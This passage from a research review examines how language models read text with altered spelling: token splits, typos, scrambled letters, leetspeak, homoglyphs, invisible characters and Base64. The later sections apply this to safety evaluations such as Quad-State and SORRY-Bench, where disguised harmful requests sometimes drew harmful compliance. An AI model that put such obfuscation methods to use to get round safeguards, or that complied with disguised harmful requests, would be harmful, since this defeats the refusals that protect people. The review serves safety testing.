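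The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families. The number of layers depended on how a model represents position. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers to close 80% of the gap, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. Neither model size nor training data distinguished the two groups.

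Activations in early layers also predict whether the model will recover a word. Busigin and Pinter found a single direction in Llama's third layer that correctly ranks a clear success against a clear failure about 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in running text. A developer could in principle use this to flag a misread word before the model answers. But the method compares each word with an intact single-token version, so it leaves out rare words, technical terms and most names.

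### Text divided into single letters

The most extreme division gives a model every letter as a separate token. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested three models this way on four question-answering benchmarks. At each layer they listed the five vocabulary entries closest to the stream at every letter, and calculated a recovery score:

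$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

Here 𝒯 is the set of distinct tokens in the text when it is divided normally, and 𝒫 is the set of entries on the lists at layer ℓ. Suppose "The museum opens at nine." normally has six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. If the lists at some layer include all of them except "museum" and "opens", the score there is 4/6, or 67%. A token counts even if it appears in the wrong place in the sentence, which could inflate the score. When Yang and colleagues counted only matches at the positions of a word's own letters, the scores were slightly lower but followed the same pattern.

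The table gives the range across the four benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens (%) | Loss with single letters (points) | Highest recovery score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7–96.8 | 3.5–7.8 | 95.7–96.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3–95.6 | 2.3–9.1 | 51.1–55.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.9–88.6 | 30.8–35.8 | 55.9–71.2 |

Gemma and Qwen lose little accuracy on single-letter input, although it looks nothing like the text in their training. In the last two columns, Llama recovers more words than Qwen but loses far more accuracy.

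Timing may explain part of this. Gemma recovers most words in its early layers, whereas Llama recovers only about a quarter of them early and most of the rest much later. To see when the model needs the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them from a chosen layer onwards. For each word, they took its vector *w* from the model's output vocabulary and subtracted the part of each letter's stream *h* that pointed along it:

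$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w\rangle\, w$$

Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal began in early layers and hardly at all when it began in late ones. In Llama, removing even the early quarter of the words lowered accuracy a lot, while removing words that appeared later had almost no effect. The model seems unable to use a word that emerges in late layers to answer the question.

Within a model family, larger models recover more words early, and their scores fall less. On one benchmark of easy science questions, splitting the input into single letters lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Differences between families remain unexplained. Mistral 7B recovers words about as well as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but its score on the same benchmark fell by 58.4 points.

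In another experiment, Yang and colleagues stopped the letters of each word from attending to one another. In the early layers, this lowered both recovery and accuracy. They also tested the effect on the word "France" in the question "What is the capital of France?" With attention intact, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When they blocked attention among the letters of "France", "Paris" fell to 0.18, just ahead of "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The top answers were still capitals, but the model had largely lost the information about which country was meant. A model that fails to understand a word can therefore give a sensible answer to a slightly different question.

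### What instruction tuning adds

*Broken Tokens?* measured how much of their normal performance three instruction-tuned models kept on twenty benchmarks.

| Model | Random division | Single letters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

On the four benchmarks that Yang and colleagues also used, Qwen scored 2.6 to 9.2 points lower when words were given as single letters, nearly the same drop as in their experiment.

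Dividing text in an unusual way can even help when a task depends on individual characters. Llama counted letters in words correctly 73.5% of the time when it received the letters one by one, up from 66.5%. Its accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the digits were grouped in threes from the right instead of the left.

Base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, could recover words from unusual fragments, even though their replies made them appear to fail completely. Given a request in single letters, a base model produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear", sometimes on the right topic but barely readable. But when asked to repeat an unusually divided word while correcting any typos, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. In another test, the models saw a real typo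 and a correctly spelled word in odd pieces, and had to pick the misspelled one. They scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

*Broken Tokens?* attributes both results to what the two kinds of model learn to do. An odd division looks like bad spelling to both. A base model continues text in the same style, so it adds bad spelling of its own, while instruction tuning teaches a model to reply fluently however the request is written. As evidence, the researchers fine-tuned a small base model on requests and replies, after which 78.6% of the words in its output were common English words. The figure was 7% without the markers that separate a request from its reply.

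If this is right, a model can already read unusual tokens after pretraining, before it has learned to refuse. The mismatched generalisation hypothesis assumes this, though the word-repetition test covered only one model family.

English may also be an unusually easy case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested newer models in 27 languages. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its normal score when words were divided at random and 41.0% when they were split into single letters. Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and 16.1%, and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% and 20.9%. Losses were larger in languages whose words normally take more tokens. Most of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi chose unusual divisions with almost the same number of tokens as the normal one, so longer input does not explain most of it.

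They also fine-tuned Qwen on English science questions, repeating each one with its text split in up to thirty different ways. Averaged over all languages, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 69.2% on text split into single letters and from 78.3% to 81.8% on text split into normal tokens. The relative loss from using single letters barely changed, from 16.0% to 15.5%, so the training mostly made the model better at answering the questions.

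### When the letters themselves are wrong

Nearly all these experiments kept the spelling correct and changed only how words were split. The pieces "doct" and "or" still spell "doctor" when joined. The typo "doctro" gives the model "doct" and "ro", which it has to map to "doctor" even though they don't spell it in either order.

Kaplan and colleagues also misspelled words by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one, then looked for the original word in Llama 2's layers as before. At the best layer, the model recovered about 40% of the misspelled words, half the rate for correctly spelled words split into pieces. Across all layers, it recovered 66% of the misspelled words and 93.2% of the correctly spelled ones. Tests that split correctly spelled text in unusual ways are therefore likely to overstate how well a model reads misspellings.

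While other studies focus on correct spelling, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* identifies neurons and attention heads that become especially active when the input contains typos. These components also help the model understand ordinary text. Neurons in either the early or the late layers can repair a typo from its immediate surroundings, even if the other group is inactive. Neurons in the middle layers are mainly responsible for repairs that depend on the wider context. The attention heads also draw on the context broadly, whereas joining "po" to "or" mainly requires information from the neighbouring fragment. Correcting a misspelling thus seems to involve more of the model than joining correct fragments does.

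Everyday typing errors reduce performance modestly. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages, using a program that imitates slips on each language's keyboard and leaves numbers alone. With one typo per ten words, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their average score. Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost less than smaller ones, but Qwen models showed no such trend.

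English was among the languages least affected by typos. At this typo rate, OLMo's score fell 3.0% and Qwen's fell 5.6%, while Gemma scored slightly higher than on clean text. In Bengali, scores fell 5.9% for OLMo, 10.6% for Gemma and 17.5% for Qwen. So an occasional typo in an English request is unlikely to stop a model from understanding it.

Heavier damage to spelling lowers accuracy more, especially on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell from around 40% on clean text to around 27% at seven typos per ten words. The kind of typo also matters. At that rate, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 38.8% of the mathematics problems with keyboard-like typos but only 12.0% with typos that ignored the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretraining text already contains many realistic typos. Someone who disguises a word on purpose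 has no reason to make a typist's errors, so deliberate disguises may cause larger losses than ordinary typos do.

Zhao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning raised scores without making models more robust to typos. This seems to contradict *Broken Tokens?*, but the two studies measured different things. In *Broken Tokens?*, instruction tuning helped mostly by stopping models from producing garbled replies. Zhao and colleagues gave every model three worked examples, which probably showed the base models what a proper answer looked like. Their scores were closer to a measure of comprehension, and in *Broken Tokens?* the base and tuned models were about equal on that too.

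### Scrambled words

Scrambling goes further than a typo because it can leave hardly any two letters in their original order. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, gave models 418 sentences from recent news, which they were unlikely to have memorised, and asked for the originals. They scrambled the words in three ways: keeping the first and last letters in place, keeping only the first, or moving all the letters. To score an answer they used edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Oepns", for example, is two edits from "opens". The recovery rate is the share of the total distance that the model removes:

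$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\sum ED(\text{original},\text{scrambled}) - \sum ED(\text{original},\text{recovered})}{\sum ED(\text{original},\text{scrambled})}$$

The leading models of the time performed fairly similarly when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place. Most got much worse as the scrambling became more severe, but GPT-4 stayed above 95% even when every letter could move. GPT-4 also solved 64.2% of a set of mathematical word problems in which every word was fully scrambled and the digits were untouched, compared with 66.9% in normal spelling. GPT-3.5 fell from 52.8% in normal spelling to 29.9% with the words scrambled.

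These figures are for GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but they show that even in 2023 a model could read text that most people would struggle with. Cao and colleagues had no access to the model's internals, so they could only guess at the reason, such as its size or the amount of misspelled text in its training data.

Restoring the exact text of a scrambled passage is harder than identifying its meaning. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on scrambled fixed expressions, which have only one conventional order. The models often explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the character order. A model may therefore interpret a scrambled request correctly even when it cannot restore the original text.

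Losing the order of letters removes some information, because different words can have the same letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) counted such cases among the 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. Only 0.12% of the words become indistinguishable from another word when the inner letters lose their order, as "form" and "from" do. The share is 1.27% when all the letters lose their order.

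These are shares of the vocabulary, in which each word counts once, but some of the words are very common. The words affected by inner scrambling occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, which is one word in forty in a corpus of roughly 100 million. The same calculation for full scrambling gives about 36 million occurrences, over a third of the text. The affected words include "with" (the same letters as "whit"), "there" ("three") and "who" ("how").

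Context resolves most of the ambiguity. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out each ambiguous word and had BERT, an older Google model that fills in gaps, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time for words with the same inner letters and 97.0% for words with the same letters overall. It did much worse on some pairs, scoring 39% on "spectre" against "sceptre". These overall scores overstate the model's ability because the rest of the sentence was in normal spelling, and always choosing the more common word would already do well on pairs such as "with" and "whit".

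They also trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, with some or all of the letters in each longer word sorted alphabetically. On a standard set of language tests, a model trained on normal text averaged 0.712. Sorting only the inner letters gave 0.675, which rose to 0.709 with four times as much training. Sorting all the letters gave 0.694, and further training did not improve it, which suggests that the positions of the first and last letters carry information that context cannot fully replace. But sorting always turns a given word into the same string, so these models could learn it as a new spelling. A randomly scrambled word may be a string that never appeared in a model's training data.

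## Which altered spellings trouble people and which trouble models

The same altered spelling can cause little trouble for people and a lot for models, or the reverse, because people read shapes and models process tokens. The entries in the table are all inferences from research on letter position, letter shape and tokens, and the experiments below support only some of them.

| Alteration | Expected cost to a person | Expected cost to a model |
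|---|---|---|
| Inner letters transposed | small | depends on which tokens the swap breaks |
| First letters transposed | larger | much the same as for inner letters |
| Leetspeak | small if the digits look like the letters | small only if the substitution is common in training text |
| Homoglyphs | almost none | large unless training text links the two characters |
| Invisible characters | none | grows with the number of characters |

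### Inner and first letters

Swapped letters slow people down but rarely stop them from understanding. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, gave eighty sentences to twenty young adults and twenty people aged 65 to 76. In three quarters of the sentences, every word of five or more letters had two neighbouring letters swapped. Participants answered 94% of comprehension questions correctly on average, wherever the swap was. Afterwards they circled any words they had not understood. Thirty-one of the forty circled none of the altered words and nobody circled more than two, although participants circled nine out of ten random strings such as "eoynam".

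As in the Durham experiment, reading times depended on the position of the swap. Sentences with swaps at the ends of words ("problme") took about 0.42 seconds longer than those with inner swaps ("porblem"), and swaps at the beginning ("rpoblem") added another 0.46 seconds. Outer letters are easier to see because they have a neighbour on only one side, but this can't fully explain the difference. Warrington and colleagues describe an experiment in which Johnson and Eisler filled the spaces between words with hash signs. The last letter lost its special importance but the first letter kept it, perhaps because the first letter narrows down the possible words.

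Byte-pair encoding does not treat the first letter specially. In the earlier toy vocabulary, "lower" takes two tokens, and swapping any two neighbouring letters turns it into four. "Olwer" becomes "o", "l", "w" and "er·", while "loewr" becomes "lo", "e", "w" and "r·". The effect depends on which merges the swap breaks, so in real tokenisers it will vary from word to word.

The evidence on models doesn't settle whether first letters matter more than other letters. Most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested did worse when the outer letters could move too, but more letters also moved in that condition. The same problem affects Sperduti and Moreo's results from small BERT models trained on sorted letters. A fair test would swap one pair of letters at a time, as the reading experiments do.

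### How far Llama repairs a scrambled word

Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, varied the amount of inner scrambling and asked whether models rely more on the word itself or on its context. They used instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters and 7,556 samples from a reading-comprehension dataset. In each target word they shuffled a run of neighbouring letters, always leaving the first and last in place. The scramble ratio (SR) measures how much of the word they shuffled, and context integrity (CI) measures how much of the surrounding sentence they kept:

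$$SR = \frac{\text{inner letters scrambled}}{\text{all inner letters}} \qquad CI = \frac{\text{context words kept}}{\text{all context words}}$$

At a scramble ratio of 0.5, "relationship" becomes "relatinioshp", with five of its ten inner letters out of place. The researchers also removed context words, replacing each with an underscore. They tested five levels of scrambling and five levels of context, each from 0 to 1, in all 25 combinations.

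Their measure of recovery, SemRecScore (short for semantic reconstruction score), is a cosine similarity at each layer *L*:

$$S_L = \frac{\langle u_L, v_L\rangle}{|u_L|\,|v_L|}$$

Here *S* is the score, *u* is the model's vector for the original word (a single token), and *v* is the model's vector at the last fragment of the scrambled word. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means the model represents the scrambled word much as it represents the original.

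At the input, the two vectors were unrelated even when the scrambling was light. The score then rose through the layers. The paper describes recovery at the last layer as near-perfect for a scrambling ratio of 0.25, while fully scrambled words reached only about 0.5. It also gives the gap between these two scores as 30%, which would put the "near-perfect" score at 0.7 or 0.8. Context made hardly any difference. Lightly scrambled words scored slightly lower without any context, and in the 3-billion-parameter model, fully scrambled words scored nearly the same with any amount of context.

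The 70-billion-parameter model's scores for heavily scrambled words rose at first and then declined in the later layers, whereas the smaller models' scores kept rising. The researchers suggest that the larger model reinterprets such strings as unrelated to the original word. The decline may instead occur because the late layers are predicting the next token, which is how Kaplan and colleagues explained a similar decline for correctly spelled words. Testing whether the model could still answer questions about the word would help distinguish between these explanations.

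To check the score, the researchers compared pairs of scrambled versions of the same word. When the two versions differed greatly in scramble ratio, the one with the lower score almost always changed the model's predicted continuation more. This supports the score, but not strongly, because any two measures that worsen with scrambling would agree in this way.

The researchers also added up the attention from a word's last fragment to all of its fragments. This total rose with scrambling in every layer, and largely the same attention heads were responsible each time. The pattern was similar in the 3-billion-parameter model without any context. They conclude that models follow a fixed procedure based on the form of the word, while people turn to context when the form is too damaged. However, heavier scrambling may split a word into more fragments, which can raise the total even if the procedure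 stays the same.

The choice of words also limits the conclusion about context. The study tested only long, common words, since every target had at least ten letters and was a single token when spelled correctly. "Relatinioshp" could hardly mean anything but "relationship", so context adds little. Context matters much more when the string is "form" and the writer may have meant "from". Sperduti and Moreo found that BERT could usually choose between such words from context alone. But BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, while Llama's attention only reaches backwards, so the words after a target can't affect its score.

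Short words also cannot be lightly scrambled. In a ten-letter word, a ratio of 0.25 means swapping two of the eight inner letters. The same swap in "jugde" affects two of the three inner letters, a ratio of 0.67. Llama's almost complete repair of light scrambling may therefore not extend to short words with a single swap.

### Do people read by the shape of the word?

*Word Form Matters* contrasts models with people based on the claim that people recognise words mainly by "holistic shape matching". Its source for this claim is *The Science of Word Recognition*, an essay by Larson (2005), a reading psychologist at Microsoft, who argues the opposite: "Word shape is no longer a viable model of word recognition."

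Larson rejects the theory that people recognise words by their shape, but takes the evidence for it seriously. Proofreaders missed "tesf" for "test" 13% of the time but "tesc" only 7%. This could be because the outline of "tesf" is closer to that of "test", or because the letter "f" looks more like a "t" than "c" does. Paap, Newsome and Noel used misspellings of "than" to separate the two explanations.

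| Misspelling of "than" | Outline of the word | Replacement letter | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| tban | same | similar to "h" | 15% |
| tnan | different | similar to "h" | 19% |
| tdan | same | dissimilar | 8% |
| tman | different | dissimilar | 10% |

Readers missed more errors when the wrong letter looked like the right one, and keeping the word's outline made no reliable difference. In an eye-tracking experiment by Rayner, a string near the edge of vision changed into "chart" as the reader's eyes moved to it. Readers who had first seen "ebovf", which has the same outline but none of the letters, looked at "chart" for 300 milliseconds. Those who had first seen "chovt" looked for 240, and those who had seen "chart" all along looked for 210. The preview "CHART" worked as well as "chart" despite its different outline, so readers must have identified the letters.

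Later work agrees with Larson. Massol and colleagues describe a general consensus that people recognise words by their letters, at least in alphabetic scripts, and Perea and colleagues begin their leetspeak study by saying that people don't read words as a whole. People and models therefore differ less than *Word Form Matters* proposes, since both build words from smaller parts, people from letters and models from tokens. People may still rely more on context as the damage increases, but that paper has no human participants, so it can't compare people and models directly. In priming experiments, people also recognise lightly altered words without a surrounding sentence.

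### Digits that look like letters

People can read leetspeak because its characters look like the letters they replace, and Perea and colleagues found that these characters need not be digits. Students who did not know leetspeak took 556 milliseconds to recognise words such as MATERIAL when the prime contained similar-looking symbols, such as a euro sign for E, and 558 milliseconds when the prime was the word itself. Because the symbols have no numerical value, this suggests that readers treat both symbols and digits as badly drawn letters.

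A model can't use this resemblance because its input has already been converted to numbers, as *A blind spot for large language models* (2023) points out. It can still learn facts about the shapes of letters from text, but this knowledge may be patchy. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) describes a model that could describe the letter H but wrongly denied that its top and bottom halves match. Models have improved greatly since then, but text input still reaches most of them as tokens.

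A model therefore knows that "3" can stand for "e" only because people have written it that way in its training text. Models should then read common substitutions well and new ones poorly, even when both look equally obvious to a person, but these studies don't test this prediction directly. Several digits in a row may be hard for both people and models. Perea and colleagues suspect that the effect would weaken for people if the digits began to look like a real number. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes could turn the "573" in "573p", written for "step", into a single token, with no separate characters for the model to match to letters.

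### Homoglyphs

Homoglyphs show the difference between people and models most clearly. If a font draws the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" identically, a person can't see the change. Even imperfect matches made little difference to people in some experiments. *Breaking the boundaries* describes work in which "obiect" was about as good a prime for OBJECT as the correct spelling, and "docurnent" was nearly as good as "document" for DOCUMENT. A model can connect the substitute to the original character only if it learned that connection in training.

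*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) tested people and the language-processing systems of the time on text in which random characters had been replaced with similar-looking ones. The systems did markedly worse than on normal text, while people were affected only mildly or not at all. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models often recognise a homoglyph, or lookalike character, and restore the original. But most of them failed to identify one variant of the digit 7 that people read easily. The researchers were looking for characters that models miss, so the result doesn't show how common such characters are.

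If tokens cause the problem, a model that reads text as an image should be less sensitive to altered spelling. *See the Text* (2025) supports this. It compared a model's representations of original and corrupted text, and in one example the similarity was 0.90 with image input and 0.53 with tokens.

### Invisible characters

Invisible characters don't make text harder for people to read. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether these characters could stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. They inserted one to three invisible characters after every visible one in a set of school mathematics problems. With one invisible character after each letter, "the" becomes six tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with reasoning mode switched on for both Qwen models.

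| Model | Clean text | One each | Two each | Three each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Splitting the words accounts for only a small part of the difficulty. Llama still solved 88.3% of the problems when Zhuo and colleagues presented them in single-letter tokens with nothing between them. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the extra characters, whether or not a person can see them. Asterisks lowered Qwen's accuracy far more than one invisible character used throughout. A capital A after each character lowered it further, to 3.2%, because the tokeniser often merged the A with a neighbouring letter. This additional loss disappeared when the researchers forced every character into its own token.

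The models could sometimes recover the text by writing it out. With its reasoning mode off, the smaller Qwen model tried to restate the problem in clean text 67.3% of the time, and it was right more often when it did (49.6% against 33%). Llama tried in only 5% of its responses. Showing the models one worked example of a restated problem raised Qwen's accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% and Llama's from 10.0% to 50.8%. Llama therefore scored low without the example partly because it didn't use an ability it had.

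Maddula found that invisible characters left comprehension largely intact in the five small open-weight models. Llama's results may differ because of the number of characters inserted, since Zhuo and colleagues put at least one after every letter. Knowing only that a text contains invisible characters is evidently not enough to predict whether a model can read it.

### Consequences for safety tests

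A homoglyph request looks like ordinary English on a screen, but a model that gives no harmful answer may have failed to understand it rather than refused it. The tester's own reading shows only that a person could understand the request. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* that researchers usually rely on intuition to decide whether altered text is legible even to people. They collected human judgements to measure this properly, but a better measure of human legibility still doesn't show what tokens the model receives.

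A tester can check comprehension by giving the same model harmless questions in the same altered spelling and marking the answers. The prompts should otherwise match those in the safety test, because adding a single example to the prompt multiplied Llama's accuracy by five. The check should also include text that people find unreadable. In 2023, GPT-4 could restore sentences in which every word was fully scrambled, so a tester who drops such requests as gibberish may exclude some that the model understands.

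## When the model fails to understand the request

Maddula designed the Quad-State evaluation to separate misreading from refusal. A language model wrote 300 harmful requests in plain English, 50 in each of six categories such as cybercrime and harassment. A program then used fixed rules to convert each request into six altered forms. Five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each answered all 2,100 prompts once, giving 10,500 answers.

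A simple rule labelled empty answers as indeterminate and 1,687 brief refusals as safe responses. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large model from NVIDIA, assigned each remaining answer one of the study's four labels. Its input was the original request, the altered version and the answer.

Maddula checked these labels against a second model, which agreed on 133 of 145 answers. A person who labelled 100 random answers without seeing the judge's labels agreed on 93. Agreement was much lower on the distinction that matters most here, between safe responses and comprehension failures. Maddula picked 25 more answers to heavily altered requests, all of which the judge had given one of those two labels, and the person agreed on only 15.

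### Results for each form

The table gives the percentage of answers with each label.

| Form | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87 | 76.87 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Emojis | 20.27 | 79.60 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Invisible characters | 17.20 | 82.13 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Homoglyphs | 16.87 | 76.33 | 6.33 | 0.47 |
| Leetspeak | 2.40 | 60.40 | 36.47 | 0.73 |
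| Leetspeak with some homoglyphs | 2.40 | 62.40 | 34.47 | 0.73 |
| Base64 | 0.13 | 32.93 | 65.60 | 1.33 |

The invisible characters caused almost no misreadings, probably because they were in one block before the request and another after it, and did not break up its words.

In leetspeak, harmful compliance fell by 20 percentage points and safe responses fell by 16, with misreadings taking the place of both. The share of leetspeak requests misread ranged from 3% for Gemma 2 9B to 84% for Mistral 7B, with Gemma 3 4B at 16% and the two Llama models at 37% and 42%. The models tested were compressed 4-bit versions, which may read altered spelling less well than the full versions.

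Every altered request has a plain original, so Maddula could also compare how models answered the same request in different forms. When the requests were in plain text, 343 answers gave harmful help. The next table shows how the same models answered those requests in other forms.

| Form | Still harmful | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 240 | 102 | 1 | 0 |
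| Homoglyphs | 207 | 82 | 51 | 3 |
| Leetspeak | 26 | 67 | 242 | 8 |
| Base64 | 0 | 34 | 299 | 10 |

Some requests that got harmful answers in plain text did not get them in disguised spelling. With homoglyphs, more of these requests got safe responses than were misread, while with leetspeak and Base64 most were misread. Of the models' 253 harmful answers to homoglyph requests, 46 were to requests that the same model had not helped with in plain text. There were ten such answers in leetspeak. Some of these are probably due to chance, since each model answered each prompt only once.

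The leetspeak figures also depend on the judge. The person who checked the labels reviewed 29 answers to leetspeak, mixed and Base64 requests that the judge had labelled comprehension failures. They confirmed 19 and relabelled six as safe responses, two as indeterminate and two as harmful compliance. If two in 29 of the 547 comprehension failures in leetspeak were also harmful compliance, there would be about 38 harmful answers in addition to the 36 recorded. A sample of 29 is far too small to establish this, but the true rate of harmful compliance in leetspeak could easily be double the reported 2.40%.

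### What the misreadings looked like

Maddula describes three patterns. In the first, "hallucinated benignity", a model outputs a claim that it has decoded a Base64 text, then answers a harmless request that nobody made. Mistral responded to requests for help with cyberattacks by giving a recipe for tomato sauce, instructions for folding a paper aeroplane and the opening lines of *Hamlet*. Gemma 3 4B responded to a request about making a chemical by planning a pineapple-themed birthday party. These models apparently recognise Base64 as something to decode, but can't decode it correctly.

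"Structural collapse" occurs when a model takes the digits in leetspeak literally. Mistral interpreted "573p-by-573p", leetspeak for "step-by-step", as a request to download an image of 573 by 573 pixels.

The third pattern, "language drift", appeared with homoglyphs. Llama 3.1 8B wrote Cyrillic text in response to 23 of the 300 homoglyph requests, presumably because the substituted letters were Cyrillic. A model can drift without misreading the request. Llama 3.2 3B sometimes began a refusal in Cyrillic and then went back to English, and such an answer counts as safe if it declines the request.

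The first two patterns are easy to spot because the model tried to answer, but when it simply refuses, it may have misread the request without any visible sign. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that process sound and images, deals with this by testing understanding separately from refusal. It uses the term "reflexive refusal" for cases where the model refuses a request it didn't understand, a category that the Quad-State labels don't have.

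### Requests the models understood

If misreading explains most of the drop in harmful answers, an obvious next step is to leave the misreadings out. Let *H* be the number of harmful answers and *S* the number of safe responses. By the study's definitions, the model understood the request in both cases, so the rate of harmful compliance among understood requests is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{understood}) = \frac{H}{H+S}$$

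In plain text this is 343 out of 1,496 (22.9%), and in leetspeak it is 36 out of 942 (3.8%). Taken at face value, these figures mean that the models refused more reliably in leetspeak than in plain text when they could read the request. That would be good news for safety and evidence against mismatched generalisation, but the calculation has several problems.

The most serious is that one model supplied most of the harmful answers. Mistral 7B gave 1,053 of the 1,232 harmful answers across all seven forms. It helped with 91% of the requests in plain text, and it was also the worst at reading leetspeak, so it makes up a fifth of the understood requests in plain text but at most a twentieth in leetspeak. The results for each model make it possible to calculate its rate separately. (The number of indeterminate answers that Mistral gave in leetspeak is uncertain, so some of the figures are limits.)

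| Harmful answers among understood requests | Plain text | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 273 of 299 (91%) | 25 of at most 47 (at least 53%) |
| The other four models | 70 of 1,197 (6%) | 11 of at least 895 (1%) |
| All five | 343 of 1,496 (23%) | 36 of 942 (4%) |

When Mistral understood a leetspeak request, it gave harmful help at least half the time. The overall leetspeak rate for the five models is only 3.8%, mainly because Mistral understood so few requests that it has little weight in the total. If Mistral had the same weight in leetspeak as in plain text, the overall rate would be between 12% and 15%.

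Harmful compliance among understood requests fell in both groups, but the spelling may not have made the models more likely to refuse. The requests a model can read in leetspeak are not a random sample. They may be shorter, or contain a recognisable word that also makes the harm obvious. Many answers from Mistral and Gemma 3 4B are also unfinished, so the judge had to label them from the beginning alone.

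Bare refusals are another problem, because the calculation assumes the model understood every request it refused. Zhang and colleagues found that models refused nearly every request in two encodings they could not read. One of those models was Llama 3.1 8B, which in Maddula's study gave safe responses to about 73% of the Base64 requests. Some of these may have been refusals of text it had not understood. The same could be true of many of the 906 safe responses in leetspeak. If so, the denominator of 942 is too large and the true rate is higher than 3.8%.

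The leetspeak prompts also ended in two emojis, which the plain ones lacked. When Maddula added emojis to correctly spelled requests, harmful compliance dropped to 1% or less in both Gemma models, and neither model misread any requests. But those prompts also wrapped the request in a question. Prompts with invisible characters included a similar question but no emojis, and had almost the same effect on these models. Prompts with homoglyphs included an emoji but no question, and had little effect. This suggests that the question caused the drop rather than the emojis, so the emojis probably did not distort the leetspeak result much. Only a leetspeak test without emojis could confirm this.

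Finally, the study had no harmless requests in the same spelling for comparison.

### Misspellings and encodings in SORRY-Bench

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), an older and larger benchmark, has the same difficulty. It contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories, and rewrites each one in twenty ways. One rewriting adds misspellings, and four encode the instruction in numeric character codes, Morse code or one of two simple ciphers. The benchmark reports how often a model fulfils an instruction, meaning that it gives substantial help. Every other response counts as a refusal, and the guidelines for human annotators explicitly include nonsense replies in that category.

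The table shows the results for eight models, all now several generations old. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Fulfilment in plain text (%) | Change with misspellings | Change with encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | +5 | −30 to +16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 0 | −16 to −14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | +8 | −22 to −20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | +1 | −35 to −32 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | +12 | −18 |
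| Vicuna 7B | 35 | −2 | −34 to −30 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | +2 | −67 to −65 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | +1 | −68 to −67 |

The encodings lowered fulfilment by about 15 to 68 percentage points in every model except GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the models failing to understand or carry out the encoded instructions, often producing nonsense instead. Fulfilment ended up between 0% and 5% in all seven of these models, so the size of each drop mostly reflects how much the model complied in plain text. OpenChat, which complied the most in plain text, therefore shows the largest apparent gain in safety.

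Misspellings, by contrast, raised fulfilment in six models, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in one, with an average rise of about three points. A change of one or two points is only four to nine requests out of 440, so only GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B showed clear increases. GPT-4 wrote the misspelled versions and may have changed the wording as well. Even so, the large apparent gain in safety disappears when models can still read the request, as they usually can with ordinary misspellings.

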